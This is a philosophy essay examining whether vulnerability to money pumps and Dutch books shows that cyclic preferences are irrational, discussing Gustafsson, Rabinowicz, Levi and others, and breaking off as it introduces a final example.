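# Does vulnerability to exploitation show that cyclic preferences are irrational?

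## Preference cycles, money pumps and the two steps of the argument

Most decision theorists leave it to the agent whether to prefer coffee to tea, but they require her preferences to be consistent with one another. One of the most familiar requirements is that preferences not be cyclic, as they are when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is that another person can exploit them with a money pump, a series of trades that each look agreeable to the agent but leave her paying for something she could have kept for free. It took decades to settle whether a money pump works on a clear-headed agent. Whether it would show that she is irrational is a separate and harder question.

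In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives an example of cyclic preferences. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two lumps and three, so in each of these pairs she prefers the cup with less sugar, to keep her intake down. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and since she has a sweet tooth she prefers three. If A, B and C are the cups with one, two and three lumps, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

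These are strict preferences, with no ties. She strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when she ranks X at least as high as Y but does not rank Y at least as high as X. This definition rules out a cycle of two options, so the smallest possible cycle has three. Acyclicity is the requirement that strict preferences never form a cycle, however many options are involved. Transitivity is a stronger condition, which requires that anyone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C.

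A second coffee drinker cares only about taste, so she is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but she prefers three to one. Her strict preferences contain no cycle, so she satisfies Acyclicity. She violates Transitivity because she ranks one lump at least as high as two, and two at least as high as three, but does not rank one at least as high as three. The simplest money pumps work on the first drinker but not on her, and Gustafsson needs additional principles to extend the argument to her.

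Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), gives several reasons to think that a clear-headed person could have cyclic preferences, most of which come from comparing options in more than one respect. For example, people can save time by crossing a handsome lawn. One more crossing never does visible damage, so it always looks like an improvement. But after enough crossings the lawn is ruined, and everybody would rather have had none. Each comparison is sensible on its own, but together they form a cycle.

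### The dean and the three contracts

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes 1955) introduced the original money pump and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. In it, a Mr. S. has three academic posts to choose from and a cynical department head to deal with. Gustafsson retells the story with a dean, keeping the year as 1955. The candidate holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A), and the other two contracts are for an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank outweighs the $500 difference in pay. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs rank.

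The dean has heard about this. He hints that he could offer the assistant professorship in return for money. The candidate gives him $20 and trades A for C. The dean then mentions the associate professorship, which the candidate prefers to C, and the candidate pays another $20 to switch. Finally, the dean recalls that the candidate prefers a full professorship to an associate one, and gives him back contract A for a third $20. The candidate now has his original offer and $60 less, and the dean is ready to offer him contract C again.

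The name "money pump" came ten years after the story, from a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, explains the metaphor with an ice-cream seller, Mr Whippee, who draws money from a customer called Jones as one draws water from a pump, while telling her exactly what he is doing. Dougherty adds that Jones would still lose money if the seller were a kindly old man who wanted people to have the ice cream they prefer and took only a token fee.

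Three trades are not enough to show that the candidate's preferences are cyclic, since he might have changed his mind along the way. To deal with this, Davidson and colleagues suggested treating a preference as a disposition that lasts over a period, with particular choices as evidence for it. On this view, throughout the afternoon the candidate with cyclic preferences is disposed to rank the contracts in a circle.

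To pay the $20, the candidate must prefer each new contract by a margin. Gustafsson calls an option a *souring* of A, written A⁻, if it is just like A except that it is worse in one respect the agent cares about. Usually A⁻ is A with a little less money. He assumes that anyone who strictly prefers A to B also prefers some souring of A to B, though perhaps only a very slight one. Without this assumption, a person could keep her cyclic preferences and avoid every pump by never being willing to pay for a trade. The assumption seems mild, though it excludes people who care only about things that come in indivisible units. For them, Gustafsson offers a weaker version, in which the agent accepts a small chance of the loss instead of a small certain loss. Someone who does not care about having more money does nothing irrational by giving it away, so a pump for her would have to take something she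 does care about.

### Two claims

Someone who hears the dean's story may conclude directly from the candidate's losses that the candidate is irrational. Rabinowicz divides this inference into two claims. The first, which he calls Exploitability, is that an agent with cyclic preferences can be used as a money pump, which means that someone can lead her through a series of trades that returns her to what she started with but leaves her poorer. The second, Irrationality, is that this vulnerability shows her cyclic preferences to be irrational.

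One can accept Exploitability and reject Irrationality, as Rabinowicz did in 2000. One can also reject Exploitability, as many philosophers had by then, and Irrationality then has nothing to apply to. What exploitation proves is a question about Irrationality, but it becomes pressing only once Exploitability is established, and the dean's story does not establish it.

The candidate does not know what the dean has planned. He weighs each offer as if it were the last he would ever get, a habit that decision theorists call myopic choice. Had he known that the second and third offers were coming, he might have chosen quite differently. Perfectly rational people lose money to better-informed opponents all the time, so a loss counts against the agent only if it is a loss by her own judgment, given the information she has. Rabinowicz and Gustafsson both conclude that the agent must know at least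 as much as the exploiter about the offers to come. Gustafsson also records a slightly different proposal, due to Briggs, that the exploiter must behave as the agent expects, whoever knows more. On either view, the charge of irrationality is only interesting against an agent who is *exploitable* in a demanding sense, meaning that the exploiter can take money from her even after showing her the whole plan.

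The dean's scheme fails once the candidate has seen the plan, because he can reason by backward induction, predicting his last choice first and then choosing at each earlier point in light of those predictions. Suppose he has already made two trades and holds contract B. He would accept the third, because he prefers the full professorship to the associate one even at another $20. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave him with contract A and a bill of $60, while refusing it would leave him with the assistant professorship and a bill of $20. He presumably prefers the latter, so he would refuse. Accepting the first trade therefore gets him the assistant professorship for $20, which he prefers to his original contract, so he trades once and stops. If he instead preferred the full professorship at $60 to the assistant one at $20, he would predict making the second and third trades and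 refuse the first, so in this case too he would avoid paying for the contract he already had.

Looking ahead saves him only because he predicts his own later choices, including any he would rather not make. Gustafsson shows that an agent can still lose money if she surveys all the possible plans at the start and chooses a good one without asking whether she will stick to it. She may accept the first two trades to get B and then, once she holds B, trade it for A⁻ because she prefers A⁻.

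### The Upfront Money Pump

For some time, philosophers generally thought that foresight defeats the money pump. Then, in 1997, Rabinowicz found one that works even on an agent with foresight. When the agent refuses an offer, the exploiter repeats it at the next stage, for three stages in all. At the last stage she accepts the offer, since she always prefers it to what she has and no more offers will follow. At the second stage, she knows she will trade once more whatever she does now, so accepting will leave her one step further round the cycle than refusing would, and she always prefers the option one step further on. The same reasoning applies at the first stage, so she makes all three trades.

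Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, set out to remove a weak point in that reasoning. To decide at the first stage, the agent has to predict what she would do if she refused. But by the same reasoning, refusing is irrational. If she did refuse, she would have some evidence that she does not always choose well, and it is not obvious why she should still trust herself to choose well later.

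Their Upfront Money Pump avoids the problem by ending the dealings as soon as she accepts an offer. The coffee drinker starts with A, the one-lump cup, and learns in advance that there will be at most three offers. First, she can pay a few cents and keep her cup, which gives her A⁻. If she refuses, she can swap A for B, and if she refuses that too, she can swap A for C. If she turns down all three offers, she keeps A at no cost. Her preferences are A⁻ ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A ≻ A⁻. At the last offer she would take C, since she prefers three lumps to one. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to C, and since she prefers B to C, she would take B. Refusing the first offer would therefore lead to B, and since she prefers A⁻ to B, she pays. She has paid to keep a cup she already had, even though she knew every offer that could follow.

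The first offer looks absurd because it is just a request for money. It makes sense to her only because she can foresee where she will end up if she refuses.

Unlike in the older pump, her reasoning here never relies on what she would do after a mistake. Suppose that refusing the first offer were rational. Then she would reach the second offer still rational and still trusting her own rationality. If refusing the second offer were rational too, she would expect to choose rationally at the third and take C. But she prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer cannot be rational, and she would take B there. Refusing the first offer would then leave her with B instead of A⁻, which she prefers, so refusing the first offer cannot be rational either. The construction extends to cycles of any length and to any sum. If she would always pay one cent more for the preferred of two neighbouring options,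 however much both already cost, a longer chain of offers makes her pay over a million dollars at the first step.

The result rests on several assumptions. The agent knows the whole sequence of offers, and her preferences stay the same throughout. She prefers A to B by some margin, however slight. She remains rational, and expects to remain so, at every point she can reach without having chosen irrationally. Such a sequence of offers must be possible for the options in her cycle. Finally, at each point she chooses only by her preferences among the options still open to her, regardless of earlier plans or options that are gone. This last assumption is the most contested, because people who hold themselves to plans do not choose that way. If all the assumptions hold, Exploitability is true. An agent with cyclic preferences can then end up paying for what she could have kept, even with full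 knowledge and no error in her reasoning.

Given her preferences, paying is the rational choice, so if anything is irrational, it must be the preferences themselves. The second claim therefore needs some way to get from the payment to the preferences, and Gustafsson provides it with two principles. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. The second is that if a set of preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, rationality forbids those preferences in every situation. A person can accept every step of the Upfront Money Pump and still ask why either principle is true. The supposed link between the payment and the preferences can be understood in two broad ways. On the pragmatic reading, the loss is what makes cyclic preferences irrational. On the symptomatic reading, the loss is only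 evidence of an inconsistency that the preferences already contain, whether or not anyone exploits it.

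## The pragmatic reading: a cycle is irrational because it costs you

On the pragmatic reading, a critic does not have to tell the coffee drinker that she is wrong about sugar, or that there is something bad about circles as such. He only has to show her what her preferences can cost her. Rabinowicz calls this the orthodox view, and finds it in the 1955 paper about Mr. S. and in *Decision Analysis*, a 1968 textbook by Howard Raiffa. His own statement of the reasoning takes a few lines and comes to three premises:

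1. Preferences exist to guide action.
2. Cyclic preferences can guide an agent into a sure loss, by her own standards.
3. An attitude that can defeat its own purpose in this way is irrational.

This argument's main strength is that it explains why consistency matters. If a decision theorist tells the coffee drinker that she violates Acyclicity, she may reply that nobody has given her a reason to care about the axiom. If he shows her that she would pay to keep a cup she already had, she does have a reason, because she would rather have the money. He accepts her wants and checks only whether her preferences serve them. This also explains why decision theorists let her prefer either coffee or tea but forbid cycles, since nobody becomes worse off by their own judgment just by preferring tea.

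The second premise is only that cyclic preferences *can* lead to a loss. The argument has to count possible losses, because if only actual losses counted, the dean's candidate would have become irrational when he met the dean, and a candidate with the same preferences at an honest university would be rational. But most people with cyclic preferences will probably never meet anyone who sets out to exploit them.

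Given its assumptions, the Upfront Money Pump proves that a loss is possible, but not that the only purpose of preferences is to guide action, or that an attitude is irrational because it can lead to a loss. The phrase "by her own standards" is also hard to apply to someone whose standards are cyclic.

### Grounds and consequences

Rabinowicz doubts the claim of Irrationality because he thinks we have to judge an attitude from two perspectives. We have to consider how well the agent will do, by her own lights, if she has the attitude, and whether it is well grounded, meaning that she has good reasons for it in her circumstances.

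The difference is easiest to see with beliefs. A patient may feel better, and even do better, if he believes he will recover, but this gives him no evidence that he will. Conversely, a belief that fits the evidence does not become unreasonable because somebody finds a way to make money from it. Rabinowicz's main parallel is of this second kind. It concerns a person who has good reason to distrust her future opinions and whose probabilities therefore expose her to a sure loss.

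It is less obvious that preferences have grounds. But Rabinowicz suggests that to prefer A to B is to judge that A, and not B, would be worthy of choice if those were the only two options. A judgment can have reasons behind it, and he thinks the reasons can be good ones even when the preferences form a cycle. One of his examples comes from a 1987 paper by George Schumm. Someone is choosing between three boxes of Christmas tree ornaments, each of which holds a red ball, a blue ball and a green ball. She cannot tell closely similar shades of a colour apart, but she can tell shades apart when they differ enough. Suppose that she likes vivid shades, and that the boxes look like this:

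| Box | Red ball | Blue ball | Green ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | vivid | dull | medium |
| B | dull | medium | vivid |
| C | medium | vivid | dull |

She can tell vivid from dull, but she can't tell medium from either. When she compares A with B, the blue balls look the same to her and so do the green ones, but A has the nicer red ball, so she prefers A. She prefers B to C because of the green balls, and C to A because of the blue ones.

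Her only rule is to prefer an option that is better in some respect and tied in all the others. This is much harder to reject than the rule of preferring whichever option is better in most respects, which can also produce cycles. Rabinowicz gives an example of the majority rule with a hundred alternatives compared in a hundred respects. Each alternative beats the one before it in ninety-nine respects, and the first beats the last in ninety-nine as well. Even someone who prefers an option only when it is better in the overwhelming majority of respects will have cyclic preferences here.

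One way to resist the ornaments case is to say that the woman has missed some evidence. Gustafsson notes that a person can tell cups of coffee apart indirectly. If a cup with one lump tastes different from a cup with three, and a cup with two does not, then the cups with one and two lumps must differ. Similarly, A's red ball looks different from B's, and C's does not, so A's and C's red balls cannot be the same shade. She can reconstruct the whole table this way. If she wants vivid balls for their own sake, the ties then disappear. Each box has one vivid, one medium and one dull ball, so she has no reason to prefer any box unless she cares more about one colour. But if she cares only about how the balls look to her, a difference that she has to infer gives her no reason to prefer anything, and her preferences remain cyclic.

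The second way is to grant that she has a good reason for each preference but deny that this gives her a good reason to have all three. An author can have excellent evidence for every sentence in her book and still know that, in a book that long, at least one is probably false. Something similar could be true of the preferences, although it is harder to say what she would be wrong about in having all three.

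Rabinowicz concludes that if cyclic preferences can be well grounded, exploitability may not be enough to dismiss them as irrational, unless pragmatic justification is the only kind there is, a position he finds too radical to be plausible. A defender of the pragmatic argument could retreat to the much weaker claim that exploitability is one consideration against a cycle. That seems right, but it leaves open that a cycle with good enough grounds could still be rational.

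The first premise has another weakness. On Rabinowicz's account, a preference between A and B is a judgment about a choice between only those two options, and it need not settle what to do when C is also available. He calls a cycle benign if the agent can still judge some option worthy of choice from the whole set, and vicious if she cannot. If her cycle is benign, the woman in the shop can judge all three boxes equally worth buying and take one. If it is vicious, she cannot choose rationally among the three, so her preferences fail to guide her even when nobody is trying to exploit her. Yet the pump that Rabinowicz found in 1997 works on both kinds of cycle, because the exploiter never lets her choose from the whole set. Exploitability therefore does not show whether an agent's cyclic preferences can guide her choice from the whole set.

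### Bad results and good ones

Gustafsson mentions Derek Parfit's 2011 objection that cyclic preferences may also have good effects. Suppose a psychologist pays $100 to anyone whose honest answers to a questionnaire form a cycle. The coffee drinker would gain from her preferences, just as the dean's candidate lost from his. If bad effects make preferences irrational, it is unclear why good effects should not make them rational, and then the same preferences would be rational in some situations and irrational in others.

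A defender of the third premise can answer that the psychologist pays her for having the preferences, whereas the candidate lost money by acting on his. An attitude defeats its purpose only in the second case. We could change the example so that she wins the prize by trading all the way round the circle. But if she knew about the prize, she would not need cyclic preferences to win it, because anyone who wanted $100 would make the same trades. By contrast, the coffee drinker in the Upfront Money Pump loses money only because her preferences are cyclic. This is a good answer, but it now depends on how the loss comes about rather than on whether cycles do more harm than good.

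Halstead (2015), in *The Impotence of the Value Pump*, goes further than Parfit and argues that losing out in a value pump (another name for a money pump) is no reason to believe that someone is irrational. This would count against the symptomatic reading too, since that reading treats the loss as evidence of irrationality. Gustafsson takes the objection to be that bad practical results need not be a sign of irrationality. As a general claim, that is surely true. Parents who love their children are easier to blackmail than people who love nobody, and no one concludes that parental love is irrational. But the blackmailed parent pays for something she would otherwise lose, while the coffee drinker pays for something she could have kept for free. The parent's example therefore leaves open whether the coffee drinker's kind of loss is a sign of irrationality.

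The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* draws a distinction that helps locate the gap in the third premise. What it would be rational for someone to do can mean what would make her attitudes and actions cohere with one another, or what she has reason to do. Costs bear most directly on reasons. If an eccentric fined everyone who believed that Paris is in France, we would all have a reason to want to be rid of the belief, but it would be no less coherent than before. Similarly, the dean's candidate has a reason to wish that his preferences were different, at least while he is in the dean's office. Showing that the preferences themselves are at fault requires some connection between cost and coherence, which the third premise assumes without argument.

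The size of the loss raises a similar problem. According to Gustafsson, Burros complained in 1974 that money pumps need only cause negligible losses, and Schick replied in 1986 that any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough for the argument. Gustafsson agrees with Schick that exploitation is a sign of irrationality whatever the amount. This is hard to defend on the pragmatic reading. If the loss is what makes the preferences irrational, losing one cent should hardly matter, and rethinking one's preferences might well be more trouble than losing the cent. The million-dollar version of the pump avoids the complaint about size, but only for agents who keep the same preferences through that many payments.

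Gustafsson writes that his money-pump argument does not aim to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones are likely to have bad effects, and he concludes that the objections from Parfit and Halstead do not apply to it. This may well save the argument, but it abandons the pragmatic reading.

### Better off by which ranking?

The second premise is about a loss by the agent's own standards. The meaning is clear enough for the payment in the Upfront Money Pump, since the coffee drinker prefers A to A⁻.

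However, Levy observes in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that no choice will satisfy Mr. S., because whatever he chooses, he will prefer some alternative. If it is a loss to end up with one option when he prefers another available one, he loses every time, even when he has all three contracts in front of him and no department head to deal with. So the defender of the second premise needs to explain what is special about A⁻.

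The Uncovered-Choice Rule, which Gustafsson discusses, forbids an option if and only if some other option is preferred both to it and to everything it is preferred to. The coffee drinker prefers A⁻ only to B. She prefers A to both A⁻ and B, so the rule forbids A⁻. It permits A, B and C because none of them meets this condition. The rule therefore distinguishes the pump's loss from the other outcomes, even though for each option she has, she prefers another.

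But the pragmatic reading needs the stronger claim that she would be better off without the cycle. Suppose she breaks the cycle by reversing one of her three preferences, and then faces the same offers of A⁻, B and C in turn. What she ends up with depends on which preference she reverses.

| Preference she reverses | New ranking | What she ends up with | Compared with A⁻, by her old preferences |
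|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | A | better |
| A over B | B, C, A | B | worse |
| B over C | C, A, B | C | better |

In the second row, she comes to prefer two lumps to one. She takes the two-lump cup (B) at the second offer and refuses to pay, so she loses no money. But she used to prefer A⁻ to B, so by her old preferences she did better when she was exploited. She also can't use those preferences to pick the best repair, because the three possible results are A, B and C, which she ranked in a circle.

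She could instead judge the change by her new preferences. Every repair then counts as an improvement, but this test is very easy to pass, since people who have been successfully indoctrinated also tend to approve of the result. Or a critic could judge the change by some outside measure, such as her bank balance or her health. That gives a definite answer, but the pragmatic argument was appealing because it relied only on her own standards.

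Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental Rationality Revamped*, distinguishes relational appraisals, which compare one option with another, from categorial appraisals, which place an option in a category such as good or terrible. The people who cross the lawn can judge each crossing an improvement on the one before and still judge a ruined lawn terrible, whatever they compare it with. If categorial appraisals count, a cyclic agent can do badly by a standard that does not depend on her cyclic comparisons.

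This helps with the second premise but not with the pragmatic argument as a whole. Andreou holds that cyclic preferences can be rational, and that instrumental rationality sometimes calls for restraint to avoid a self-defeating pattern of choices. On her view, people who ruin the lawn are at fault for what they did, but their preferences may be rational.

### Two standards of success

Gustafsson reports and answers a related objection that the philosopher Johanna Thoma made in 2020. It also concerns what it means to do well by one's own preferences, but the difficulty comes from the passage of time. Thoma objects to the money pump for Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Roughly, Independence requires that someone who prefers one prospect to another not reverse that preference when both are mixed in the same way with a chance of some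 third result.

Suppose a gambler has an 11 per cent chance of reaching a second round, where she will have ten chances in eleven of winning $5 million. There she may swap this gamble for a certain $1 million. Seen from the start, keeping the gamble amounts to a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and swapping amounts to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. She prefers the first, but she knows that in the second round she will prefer the certain million and swap. If an exploiter offers before the first round to remove the option of swapping, for a small fee, she will pay him. She has then paid for a prospect that she could have had for free by declining to swap.

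The gambler might count as succeeding by either of two standards. By the first, she does well at any time if she gets what she most prefers among the prospects open to her then, which favours the swap in the second round. By the second, she does well if her choices serve her preferences over the prospects open to her at the start, which counts against the swap. Thoma objects that the argument against the gambler needs both standards, because neither supports both of its steps. Backward induction, which leads her to predict the swap and pay the fee, makes sense by the first standard. The argument then criticises her for paying, on the principle that she should choose at each point as she would if she were picking a whole plan in advance, and that principle makes sense by the second.

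Gustafsson replies that we can accept both standards. The gambler must then breach one of them in the second round, and someone whose preferences force her to breach a requirement of rationality is irrational, which is what the money pump was meant to show. He adds that the standards are compatible, because they never conflict for anyone who conforms to expected utility theory. He also points out that the principle in his own argument is weaker than the one Thoma attacks, since it forbids only paying for what one could have kept for free.

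The reply works if both standards are requirements. A defender of Thoma can say that they are rival accounts of success, so at most one is correct, and violating an incorrect one is no fault. The defender can also say that a person with two conflicting aims usually has to compromise between them but need not give them up. However, the gambler's two aims come from a single set of preferences, which she applies at two different times. That makes the conflict look more like a fault in the preferences than an ordinary clash between, say, career and family. It doesn't make the fee more important, since she would face the same conflict in the second round even if nobody had offered to sell her anything.

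Thoma's objection has less force against cycles, because the coffee drinker's trouble does not depend on options disappearing over time. At the first offer, she still has every prospect she had at the start. She could refuse to pay and then take the two-lump cup, which the Uncovered-Choice Rule permits. This would not require her to act against any later preference, since at the second offer she prefers B to the C she would otherwise end up with. The only preference in her way is her preference at the first offer for A⁻ over B. Considering all four options, she should reject A⁻ and may choose B, but she prefers A⁻ when she compares just those two. If her cycle is benign in Rabinowicz's sense, she can say that these are answers to different questions, one about a pair and one about a larger set. If that answer fails, her preferences conflict before she has paid anything.

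## The symptomatic reading: exploitability reveals an inconsistency already there

On the symptomatic reading, the few cents the coffee drinker pays are only a sign of a conflict in her preferences, as a fever is a sign of infection. Defenders of this view don't need to show that a cycle will ever make her lose anything, or that she would do better without it. But they do have to say what the conflict is, or at least give a reason to think there is one.

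The idea goes back further, to a debate about betting. Decision theorists measure a person's confidence in a claim with a number between 0 and 1, called a credence, and most of them hold that credences should obey the laws of probability. In a 1926 essay, the philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked that a "cunning bettor" could make a book against anyone whose credences broke these laws, so that the person would lose whatever happened. Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, treats this remark as the classic source for arguments that appeal to bad consequences. But Ramsey made it only in passing, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, what he meant to show is much debated. Just before it, without mentioning any loss of money, he had objected that such a person's choices would depend on the precise form in which the options were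 offered.

### One bet with two prices

Suppose a football fan has credence ½ that the home team will win, ½ that the away team will win, and ¾ that one or the other will win. (The figures are Rabinowicz's.) The teams can't both win, so by the laws of probability her credence that one or the other will win should be the sum of the other two, which is 1. She will buy or sell any small bet at the price that matches her credence, so a bet that pays $20 is worth $10 to her when her credence is ½ and $15 when it is ¾. A bookmaker sells her two of these bets, one on each team, for $10 each. He also buys one from her for $15 that pays if either team wins.

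| Result | Bet on home team, bought for $10 | Bet on away team, bought for $10 | Bet on either team, sold for $15 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | +$10 | −$10 | −$5 | −$5 |
| Away win | −$10 | +$10 | −$5 | −$5 |
| Draw | −$10 | −$10 | +$15 | −$5 |

She loses $5, a quarter of the $20 stake, whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book.

The two bets she buys pay $20 between them if either team wins, and nothing if the match is a draw. The bet she sells pays the same, so she loses $5 by buying something for $20 and selling it for $15. Her mistake was there before the bookmaker arrived, because she already valued the same payoff differently depending on whether it came as one bet or two.

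David Lewis, whom Levy quotes, thought this was the whole point of a Dutch book. He did not think it imprudent to have credences like the fan's, because there are not many sneaky Dutchmen about and you can refuse to do business with the ones you recognise. The fault, he wrote, is that "you have two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction." Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, also looked for an interpretation that would avoid many of the well-known objections to the Dutch book argument, and he called the fault a divided mind.

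One objection is that the fan need not value the pair of bets at the sum of their separate prices. Rabinowicz credits Schick with observing that several things each worth having may not be worth having together. Rabinowicz adds that the bookmaker can exploit the fan only because she decides on each bet separately. If she considered all three bets at once, she could easily calculate that she should refuse them.

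This shows how she can keep her money, but I don't think it justifies her credences. Suppose she has already bought the bet on the home team. A bet on the away team will still bring her $20 if the away team wins and nothing otherwise, just as it would if she held no other bets. If she cares only about the money, and the sums are small, she has no reason to value it at $10 on its own but $5 as an addition to the first bet. Yet she must value it at $5 as an addition if the pair is to be worth $15. She would then be treating an away win as half as likely when she already holds a bet on the home team, and this inconsistency remains even if she avoids the loss by refusing the package.

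A more persistent worry is that betting has little to do with whether a belief is reasonable. Christensen (1996) questioned the step from guaranteed betting losses to constraints on rational belief, and tried to remove the practical element from the argument. Roughly, he argued that a credence of ½ marks even odds as fair whether or not the believer ever wants to bet, and that something is wrong with a set of credences if the odds they mark as fair would together guarantee a loss. Maher, in *Depragmatized Dutch Book Arguments*, reconstructed this argument and two others like it and concluded that none works. He recommended relying on a representation theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as having probabilities and utilities. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, pointed out that both approaches depend on a connection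 between beliefs and preferences, and that preferences may not belong to the subject of rational belief.

Much of this dispute is irrelevant to cycles. A money pump argument moves from preferences to a conclusion about preferences, so its defenders don't have to explain how choice relates to belief. Maher's alternative doesn't help here, because such theorems normally include transitivity among their axioms, and a critic of the coffee drinker can't assume transitivity.

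For the Dutch book argument to carry over to the coffee drinker, the critic must find something to which she gives two prices. This is hard, because she compares three pairs of cups and ranks each pair once. We can derive a second ranking of A and C from her other two preferences only if we assume that preferences ought to be transitive. On that assumption, since she prefers A to B and B to C, she ought to prefer A to C, which contradicts her preference for C. The fan's case needed no such assumption, because two bets on different teams pay the same as a single bet that one or the other will win.

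### Choosing from all three at once

Perhaps the fault shows up when someone with cyclic preferences has to choose from the whole set. Levy, describing an argument that Gustafsson published in 2013, remarks that no choice would satisfy Mr. S. If the dean puts all three contracts on the desk and tells him to take one, he will prefer another to whichever he takes. The usual defences against the money pump don't help him, since there are no later offers to foresee or refuse. On this view, as Levy puts it, the threat of being fleeced is only a "dramatic device" that illustrates a defect in the preferences.

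Gustafsson thinks Davidson and his colleagues may have had this reading in mind in 1955. He takes their story about the department head to illustrate that Mr. S. would regret choosing any of the three posts, and he finds the same argument, without the money pump, in Tullock (1964). Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, disagrees with Gustafsson about nearly everything else but agrees that the department head was only an example, meant to make an existing inconsistency obvious. If they are right, the 1955 paper, which Rabinowicz cites for the pragmatic reading, was an early statement of the symptomatic one.

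Piper objects that a single choice can't reveal a cycle. If preferences are whatever a person's choices reveal, then the candidate prefers no other contract to the one he takes. To have a cycle, he must have made several choices at different times. But this objection depends on a very strict view of preference. If a preference is a disposition, as Davidson and his colleagues suggested, someone can have it before he acts on it. The candidate can already be disposed to choose A over B, B over C and C over A when the dean first shows him the contracts.

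Levy's own objection is better. Gustafsson judges the candidate's choice among three contracts by preferences that compare only two at a time. Gustafsson had replied to a similar worry by saying that we don't need to know which contract the candidate would take, since the dean can force him to take one. Levy answers that we learn nothing about someone's preferences by forcing him to choose. If the candidate's preferences among three options don't simply follow from his preferences between pairs, he may choose one of the three and have no complaint about it.

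Levy supports this with Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would look cowardly. If he has all three options, he can happily go to Rome, because that looks cultured and not cowardly.

The natural reply is that Maurice has no cycle. He distinguishes staying at home when the alternative is Rome from staying at home when the alternative is the Alps, so he is ranking four options, and he ranks them consistently. Levy accepts that this may work for Maurice. But Broome pointed out that we can't always redescribe the options to remove a cycle, because then nobody could violate Acyclicity and the requirement would be empty. If someone has similar preferences over A, B and C but sees no important difference between having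 C instead of A and having C instead of B, she really does have a cycle. Levy says that she can still regard having C instead of both A and B as different from either, and so she can choose A from the three without regret.

This last step is weaker than it looks. Maurice can tell us what the third option changes: how it will look if he stays at home. Levy's second agent sees no difference between the two pairwise versions of C, and we have to take it on trust that she sees one when all three options are present. The coffee drinker would struggle to name one, since a third cup doesn't change the sugar in the other two or how they taste. Still, Levy only has to show that Gustafsson's argument has a gap, and it does. Filling it requires the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, which says that if you ever choose A when you could have had B, you should never choose B when you could have had A. Someone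 who defends cyclic preferences has little reason to accept this principle.

Rabinowicz supplies the missing positive account with his benign cycles, in which some option is still worth choosing from the whole set. He mentions a common suggestion that all the options in a majority-voting cycle are equally worthy of choice. He also describes Howard Sobel's proposal that every cycle is benign. Sobel distinguishes how welcome each option would be, given the agent's current beliefs, from how she would compare two options on the assumption that one of them will come about. Preferences of the first kind can't be cyclic, because degrees of welcomeness are ordered from lowest to highest, but preferences of the second kind can, because the assumption may change her beliefs. For example, a candidate who assumes that he will get one of the two junior posts may conclude that the department is short of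 money and that its junior staff will have a hard time. Each of his three comparisons then rests on different beliefs, so they don't contradict each other.

The money pump works on benign cycles as well as vicious ones. So if the fault were the lack of any acceptable choice from the whole set, some people without the fault would still be exploitable. Either people can be exploitable without any fault in their preferences, or exploitability is a symptom of something both kinds of cycle share.

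Andreou objects that, even for vicious cycles, the argument begs the question if it assumes that it is irrational to take an option when one prefers another. Anyone who thinks that a cycle can be rational already believes that this is sometimes all right, since for every option in the cycle there is another that one prefers. Andreou also points out that the argument assumes there are no rational dilemmas, situations in which a person with nothing wrong with her has only impermissible options. Consider a man who makes promises to two friends in good faith and then, through no fault of his, can keep only one. It doesn't follow that he should not have made them. Perhaps the candidate at the dean's desk is in a similar position. Gustafsson's second principle rules out such dilemmas for preferences, on the ground that rationality should not depend on luck, but then the argument depends heavily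 on that principle.

### Choosing A⁻ while preferring A

Benign and vicious cycles both lead the coffee drinker to A⁻, although she ranks A above it. This is not the contradiction between ranking and choice that we were looking for, because she never chooses between A and A⁻. At the first offer her real choice is between A⁻ and B, and she takes the one she prefers.

According to Rabinowicz, the philosopher Isaac Levi accepted Dutch book arguments when all the bets are on the table at once, as they were for the football fan. She could have refused them all and been better off whatever happened, so there is something deeply wrong with her. But an agent who faces a series of offers controls only her present choice and can merely predict the rest, so at the first offer she cannot choose to keep the original cup for free. Levi conceded that her cyclic preferences cost her money, but he compared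 the payment to a tax, and one can be liable to a tax without being irrational.

Gustafsson replies that the argument is aimed at the agent's preferences, not her first choice, and that her preferences are why she can't make sure of keeping A. This is true, since nothing else stops her. But Levi had already agreed that she pays because her preferences are cyclic. Showing that this makes them defective takes another premise, such as Gustafsson's principle that one should never knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free.

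Rabinowicz answers Levi differently. Suppose the agent could settle the whole series of choices at the start, if she thought of doing so, but takes the offers one by one. Then, like the football fan, she has the option of refusing everything but fails to consider it. Rabinowicz concludes that the two arguments succeed or fail together, and he thinks neither shows anyone to be irrational. Each shows only that people who want to decide things piecemeal had better have orderly credences and preferences. He thinks transitivity has a strong claim to be a rule of rationality, but that its defenders would have to establish it in some other way.

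On this account, the loss has two causes, cyclic preferences and the habit of making each choice separately, and removing either would prevent it. We can't tell from the loss alone which of them is the fault. Taking the money out of the example helps a little.

Suppose a waiter offers the coffee drinker one of the three cups. She can take it, or refuse it and choose between the other two. She knows this from the start, and nobody charges her anything.

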